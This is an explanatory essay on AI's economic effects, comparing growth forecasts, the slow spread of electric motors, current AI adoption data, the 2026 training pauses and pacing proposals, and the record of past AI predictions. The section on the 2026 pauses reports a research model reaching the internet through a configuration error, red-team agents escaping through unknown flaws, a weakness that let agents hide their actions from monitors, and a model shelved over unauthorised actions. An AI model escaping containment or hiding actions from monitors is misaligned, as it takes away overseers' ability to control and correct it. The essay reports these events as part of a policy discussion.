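AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the economy's tasks and that companies would find it profitable for about a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He expected it to cut the cost of each by about 14%:

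0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu's calculation gives a total productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Even if companies used AI for every task, Acemoglu's calculation would give only a 14% gain, because he assumes AI makes tasks somewhat cheaper rather than nearly free. His method suits small changes and can't show what would happen if machines replaced people altogether.

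Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute explored three scenarios up to 2030 without predicting any of them. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy would be about a third larger than without AI, but workers as a group would earn no more (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Once AI had taken over those tasks, growth would slow again unless it kept taking over more.

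Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in chips and research leads to more capable AI, which automates more tasks, up to full automation, and pays for further investment. The model makes rapid expansion expensive, but Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also tested harsher obstacles, including an assumption that displaced workers never move into other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

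The most extreme figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*. According to Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41*, output in the scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter calls this absurd because practical constraints and public opposition would prevent it. *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, so its creators think growth could be even faster without an agreement.

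Such growth would be hard to measure. In the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, everyone receives a yearly payment worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The government ties the payment to the supply of computing power because most other goods have become so cheap. This 64-fold rise would let people buy far more computing, but not 64 times as much land or human care.

Economists expect much slower growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey published in 2026, in which the median economist expected American growth of 2.5% in 2030, slightly above official forecasts. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and expected growth of only about 3.5% if it happened.

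| Forecast | Growth | How much work AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth | About 5% of tasks in ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, as in business so far | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first |
| Jones and Tonetti, as in computers | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first |
| Jones, Sacher and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% a year by 2030 | Almost half of mental work by 2030 |
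| GATE, with added obstacles | 12% a year, then explosive | 40% of tasks, then all of them |
| *AI 2040* | 50% in 2032, then about 100% a year | Most jobs by the late 2030s |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap largely to weak links, but the speed of automation seems to matter more. In the formula above, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth from automation by only 40%. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI takes over about 0.5% of tasks a year, whereas 30% growth requires it to take over about 18% of the remaining tasks a year, 36 times as much.

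Weak links become crucial near the end of the process. If machines did four fifths of human work infinitely well and the displaced workers stopped working, employment would fall from about 60% of adults to 12%. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would only double. In *AI 2040*, output doubles every year for several years. That growth is possible only if machines can also do most of the remaining work, or if the economy can manage without it.

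The survey suggests that better AI alone wouldn't make the two sides agree. Economists who imagined exceptionally rapid progress still expected only 3.5% growth, far below what GATE produces with less than half of all tasks automated. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly employers would give work to AI that could already do it.

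## How fast does a new technology spread, and how fast is AI spreading?

Employers have often been slow to use technology they could already buy. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion", to distinguish it from invention. Their standard example is the electric motor in American factories.

### Forty years of factory motors

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even if only one machine was in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that a third to three quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts.

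Electric motors probably began driving factory machines in 1883. Early buyers mostly put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some owners began arranging their machines in groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Others gave every machine a separate motor and got rid of the shafts, though this became common only in the 1920s. The dates below come from Devine and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

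| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

Replacing a factory's steam engine with electric motors saved fuel worth less than 1% of total cost. Even when each motor drove a group of machines, a factory typically burned only 20 to 25% less coal, and fuel for power was between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of its products.

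Owners gained far more from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, they could place machines in the order the work was done, run cranes where the belts had been, and stop one department without stopping the rest. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker wrote that manufacturers often reported getting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

Factory owners had reasons to wait. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Power companies didn't sell cheap electricity widely until after 1914. Above all, David and Wright explain, it was unprofitable to replace a steam-age factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

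The large gains came when companies built new plants in the 1920s. For about three decades before that, factory output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the improvement reached nearly every industry. Changes in the labour market contributed alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, and employers were choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer.

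### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Much of that delay came from the engines themselves, which realised their potential only with high-pressure steam after 1850. Some of the lag with AI may also come from the technology itself, and better models would shorten that part without firms having to reorganise their work.

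In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1990) replied that an observer could have made the same complaint about electricity in 1900, when about 3% of American homes had electric light. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to about 3% a year, then slowed again after about a decade. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, finds that computers were already making a fairly large contribution to productivity growth before 1995, and he thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more of them sooner.

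### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its ordering system around AI. If sales fall by 10%, so does output per worker, although the ten have built something valuable. Statisticians would count a new machine as investment, but they mostly don't count a new way of working. When the redesign later increases sales, they record the increase as a productivity gain without subtracting the earlier effort. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, forming a J shape on a chart.

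Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied this idea to American data in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once uncounted investment connected with computers and software was included. In an earlier version of the paper (2018), they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. They described the effects of AI at that time as small but growing.

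CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites some direct evidence of the dip. Research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive before they became more productive.

The J-curve makes poor productivity figures hard to interpret, because a dip before a boom looks just like the effect of a technology that doesn't help much. An error in these figures as large as the one for computers might hide a modest benefit from AI, but it couldn't hide an economy growing by 30% a year.

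### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow a path like electricity's. By "normal" they mean that better AI methods, useful products built on those methods, and people's adoption of the products are separate processes that move at different speeds. They still expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan described four stages, with software as the example.

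| Stage | What happens in software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models get better at writing code | Research, data and computing power |
| Applications | Companies build coding agents on the models | Making a model reliable enough for a real job |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of using agents work | Training, habits and the cost of mistakes |
| Adaptation | Companies reorganise around the agents | Changes to jobs, firms, laws and institutions |

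Poor reliability is a serious obstacle to adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The essay cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan considers adaptation the slowest stage. He thinks it takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. He compares the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers to early factory owners' swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, which he says did not work. Those owners did save some coal, but they missed the larger gain.

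In the talk, he said his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. This exception is important because the full prediction starts from AI that improves itself. He added that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both statements can be true if self-improvement speeds up the methods while people still do the reorganising, but they conflict if AI becomes able to redesign companies as well as work in them.

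### How many people and firms use AI?

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. That count includes people who ask it only one question a week, which is much less than using AI to run a business. The figures for businesses are lower.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

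Changes in the survey's wording make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which produced much lower figures. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an order from President Trump. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering that they didn't know then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The share saying yes fell slightly to 24.2% and was 25.0% in the next survey.

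The older question also led some people to conclude too early that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described a fall in use at large companies in late 2025 and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use as measured by the broader question has since risen from about 30% in February to about 41% in October.

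Other surveys give higher numbers because they count different things. Most American firms are small, and a firm with five employees counts as much in the headline figure as one with 50,000. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), therefore also weighted firms by their number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports on a survey of individuals, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

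| Who uses AI | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals in the US, generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| US workers, on the job | 55% | 2026 | CBS News |
| Firms in four countries | 69% | published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

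None of these percentages is comparable with the electric motor's share of factory power, because a firm counts as a user whether AI does half its work or drafts one email. Hours of use are a closer comparison. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. That looks closer to the electric motor's share in 1899 than in 1919, although programmers surely use AI much more than executives do.

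Nine in ten of the executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or about half a percent a year.

National figures are consistent with this. US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth over the past year was no higher than the post-2019 average. AI may be contributing, but not enough to stand out in these figures.

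### Where programmers' gains go

Software should be one of the first industries to benefit, since programmers adopted AI early and need no factory to make their product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A study by He and colleagues found that developers made about twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually checks before accepting.

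Much of the gain disappears between writing code and publishing it, because someone still has to decide what to build, check each change, test the whole program and fix whatever breaks. If AI doubles the number of proposed changes, reviewers have twice as much to read.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the proportions. Suppose each release takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180%. If coding was originally 36% of the work, the number of releases rises to

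1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30 times the old number

This matches the 30% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other work would still limit them. The proportions are only illustrative, since 180% is the top of their range and some of the extra code may have been worthless.

Counting releases could also miss some of the benefit. Narayanan speculates that agents will eventually make it sensible to write software for a single person or team, which would never be released publicly. But that wouldn't explain why the additional public releases failed to attract more downloads, which may be because people have no more time to use programs than before.

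Developers could recover more of the gain if AI could test and check code as reliably as it writes it. They would still have to choose what to build, which might then become the slowest step.

### Can AI spread faster than motors did?

AI doesn't need the kind of new buildings that delayed the adoption of electricity. Companies can subscribe in an afternoon, and they replace software every few years, whereas a factory can last for decades. AI agents can also help with their own installation by writing the program that connects them to a company's records, converting old files and answering employees' questions about the new system. Once a company has worked out a good way of using agents, it can copy that method to every office at little cost.

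A technology can also spread when new companies replace old ones. The first factories to benefit fully from electricity were often newly built, and Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. Established firms have more to change. Kristina McElheran, a University of Toronto professor quoted by CBS News, says AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms in particular face friction. An AI agent can draft a new job description, but it can't make staff accept it, and it can't take legal responsibility for a mistake.

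Revenue gives one test of these arguments, and AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than the capacity of electric motors in American factories did at a similarly early stage. Todd finds that the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Devine's figures imply that motor capacity grew by at most 42% a year between 1889 and 1899.

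Revenue, however, measures how much customers spend, not how many firms have adopted AI. The share of American firms using AI was growing only about 1.5-fold a year. If revenue from businesses grew as fast as the total, average spending per firm using AI must have risen more than fivefold. This suggests most of the growth came from customers who already used AI and wanted much more of it. That is a good sign that AI is useful to them, but it doesn't mean they have reorganised their work. Todd also warns that the latest jump in revenue came mainly from Anthropic, whose growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

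Firms don't seem to be planning a sudden leap in AI use. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper found that, by late 2025, businesses were predicting their AI use six months ahead quite accurately. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. By early November, 25% were using it, slightly more than expected.

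If AI use keeps following an S-curve at the past year's pace, half of American firms will use it by around the end of 2028. Electric motors took ten years to go from a quarter of factory power to half. AI would make a similar move in a little over two years, but the share of firms using AI is much easier to raise than the share of factory power supplied by electric motors.

Adaptation could speed up as well. Electricity's large productivity gains came about forty years after the first factory motors. If AI needed only ten years from the release of ChatGPT, its gains would arrive around 2032. They might still resemble those of the 1920s, when productivity grew by about 5% a year in factories and by much less in the rest of the economy.

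## Could governments, companies or the public stop it first?

People can also slow AI development on purpose, and in 2026 some began to. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for safety reasons, but the pauses were short and most other work continued.

### The pauses of 2026

The first pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then resumed each kind of work once it judged that work safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a further pause in reinforcement learning. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

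Anthropic took a different position at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training environments.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
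|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
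| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved on 28 September |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a separate weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs.

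OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model taking unauthorised actions. By late November the company had released the model's successor, version 6.2, according to thezvi.

None of this caused much delay. The two pauses in OpenAI's reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of a doubling, and Anthropic's six weeks is about a third. These fractions overstate the delay, because some progress continued. OpenAI's new monitoring is ongoing, and the company estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. But if everything a company ran needed 20% more computing power, fivefold annual growth would provide it in about six weeks.

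### Pacing and pausing

Most people who want AI to slow down are not asking for it to stop. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, explains "pacing" by comparing AI to a car. Pausing would mean stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000.

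Amodei used the same word in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that other countries, including China, eventually join them. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

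On 30 November Amodei announced the six-week delay and proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new model before training it and would let regulators block it. He still calls stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Alongside the delay, more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

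Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, with the limits rising as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it.

### Why the companies keep going

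While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the company was far from slowing down when he made the appeal. Much of the acceleration came before his essay, so it doesn't show that he broke a promise, although the contrast looks hypocritical.

A company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. In November, three lawyers offered the companies advice on reducing that legal risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino,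 *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, 2026).

Investors seem less likely to oppose a slowdown than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though a single day's rise can have many causes. Some critics think a slowdown would benefit the companies. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway, so companies could save billions on training and sell what they already have. If she is right, the appeals for restraint are more self-interested than they sound, and therefore more likely to succeed.

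The American government has so far refused to make AI companies slow down. President Trump rejected Amodei's appeal in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In its headline, the Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

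James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid progress, had long doubted that Washington would do much to delay AI. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he attributes that doubt to political polarisation, competition with China and the failure to regulate social media, but says the employees' letter and the attack on Hugging Face have made him less sure.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who complains that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws despite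 Amodei's essays.

### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. Chinese reactions in September were hostile. The state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers learn from the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked and benefit from leaked ideas. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too.

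Giving up computing power also reduces the lead less than it seems to. A developer whose computing power grows fivefold a year had half as much about five months ago, so giving up half would set it back about five months. That would shrink the lead but not necessarily eliminate it. This applies only to a single cut. If American growth stayed lower year after year while China's did not, China would eventually overtake the United States, so the argument supports a slowdown of a year or two much better than a permanent one.

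### Voters and data centres

Opponents who can't stop a training run may still be able to block the data center it needs. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, found that such opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. By comparison, the four biggest spenders alone invested about $410 billion in 2025.

Limits in one place tend to move construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and by the time it resumed approvals in 2022, developers had begun building across the border in Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years, until the regulator adopted a policy in December 2025 that lets them connect if they can supply their own power. Texas has paused some grid approvals for data centres, but such a pause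 does not shut down existing sites and may not affect developers who generate their own power.

The public would support tighter rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That summer, Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and people who support rules in a poll may not change their vote over them. Anger about data centres tends to be about electricity bills, water and noise. A company can answer those complaints without slowing AI, for example by paying for its own power station.

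### What a lasting slowdown would need

Developers and governments would first have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI proposes thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company began publishing in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

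Amodei's most important proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

Unlike a general slowdown, a fixed wait would keep the rounds of improvement in a runaway from getting ever shorter. If every new model had to wait 60 days before helping to build another, only about six rounds could fit into a year, however capable the models became. A 14-day wait would allow 26. But each round might be a very large step, and Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI objects that even a 60-day wait would let progress accelerate dramatically.

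Someone would also have to check that companies were waiting. Outsiders can't tell whether a data centre is being used to serve customers or to design the next model, so inspectors would need to see inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

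Large clusters are easier to find. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 of them for three months. They would draw over 200 megawatts, including cooling, which would make the site hard to hide. Governments could also track where advanced chips go, since TSMC makes most of them.

But if software efficiency triples every year, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with about 6,000 chips and 8 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary-looking warehouse. A permanent limit based on computing power would therefore have to get stricter every year, and governments would eventually have to inspect small businesses. They could instead try to restrict research on better algorithms, but that is much harder to police.

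### The ozone layer and the hydrogen bomb

Countries have managed this kind of restraint before. In 1987 they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and production almost ended. A few large companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen back.

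Scientists' advice did not stop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955.

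AI has the concentrated suppliers that made CFCs manageable, but also the military value and rivalry that defeated Oppenheimer's committee. A secret algorithm would leave no trace in the atmosphere, as CFCs do. More capable AI also has no obvious substitute, although today's AI might be enough for most companies for some time. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of American working hours in August 2025, and argues that firms could gain a great deal from the models they already have. A delay would therefore do less economic harm, but that wouldn't persuade a government to accept one if it feared a rival's superintelligence.

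### What a delay would change

A slowdown of a year or two seems achievable, especially after a worse accident than the one at Hugging Face. A few American companies would have to agree, perhaps along with one new law, and China is probably far enough behind that they could slow down without losing their lead. A permanent cap would require nearly every government to keep cooperating while the banned technology gets cheaper to build. None of the companies has proposed such a cap, and the Sanders–Casar bill would bind only the United States.

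People who fear an intelligence explosion disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile. Noahpinion doubts it, because safety research would fall behind as soon as AI began improving explosively, however long people had prepared. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a delay is worthwhile because each generation of AI has to be safe enough to help build the next, and checking this takes time even if AI does most of the safety research.

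A year's delay by itself would change only the dates in the full prediction. A rule that slowed every round of self-improvement would, while it lasted, give people many more chances to stop between one generation of AI and the next. AI could still automate AI research and eventually transform the economy under such a rule.

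## How well have forecasters on each side done?

How urgent a slowdown is depends partly on whose predicted dates are credible. Many of the older dates have passed, so anyone can check those predictions. The fairest way is to judge each forecast by its original wording and date, and by that standard both sides have made some bad forecasts.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still can't more than sixty years later.

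Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. AI now matches specialists on some kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Garicano estimates that reading scans takes up less than a third of a radiologist's job. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading scans, and that he got the timing wrong.

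Some recent predictions missed by much less. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a list of forecasts that were due that year, and rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a little over eight months after the deadline, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof for one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations.

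In 2010 Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from one of his books and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same book's predictions into 172 and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated fewer than half as true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half as plainly false. Kurzweil's ratings were higher partly because a technology can be on sale without being widely used, and judges can differ on whether that makes a prediction correct. For example, he predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating it to computers. The software existed, but most people still typed.

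### Driverless taxis

In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the taxi company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, planned in 2018 to add up to 20,000 Jaguars over two years, which could provide a million trips a day. At the end of 2020 Waymo had a small driverless service near Phoenix, and Tesla had none.

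Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. That is about 70,000 a day, or 7% of the million daily trips Waymo had in mind in 2018. But rides grew tenfold in only about two years, and at that pace Waymo would reach a million a day in 2028. Its crashes per million miles have also fallen every year since 2023.

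Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has tracked how well his own sceptical predictions have done. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, mostly in the form "no earlier than", and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) scores the latest batch. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He also predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people wash and get out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van into a house. He has yet to see a convincing demonstration of either.

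Brooks's record on taxis is weaker than he makes it look. He expected no major American city to have a driverless service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo already seems to offer one. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

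Yet Brooks agreed to count services with remote help when he scored another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. If those services count there, they should also count for the 2032 prediction, which would then have been wrong by most of a decade. The 50-city prediction still looks likely to hold. Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and it is now in 15, but it would have to more than triple that number during 2027 to reach 50.

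A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right, because it holds even if the event never happens. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but expects to mark them as "not wrong".

### Limits that failed to appear

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would delay the singularity. The more scientists learned about the brain, the more complicated it turned out to be, and Allen and Greaves thought software could not match human intelligence until scientists understood how the brain produces it. A year later a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI systems have since learned to write programs and prove theorems, though scientists still lack that understanding. The argument has held up poorly so far, but it is too early to judge Allen and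 Greaves's prediction that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

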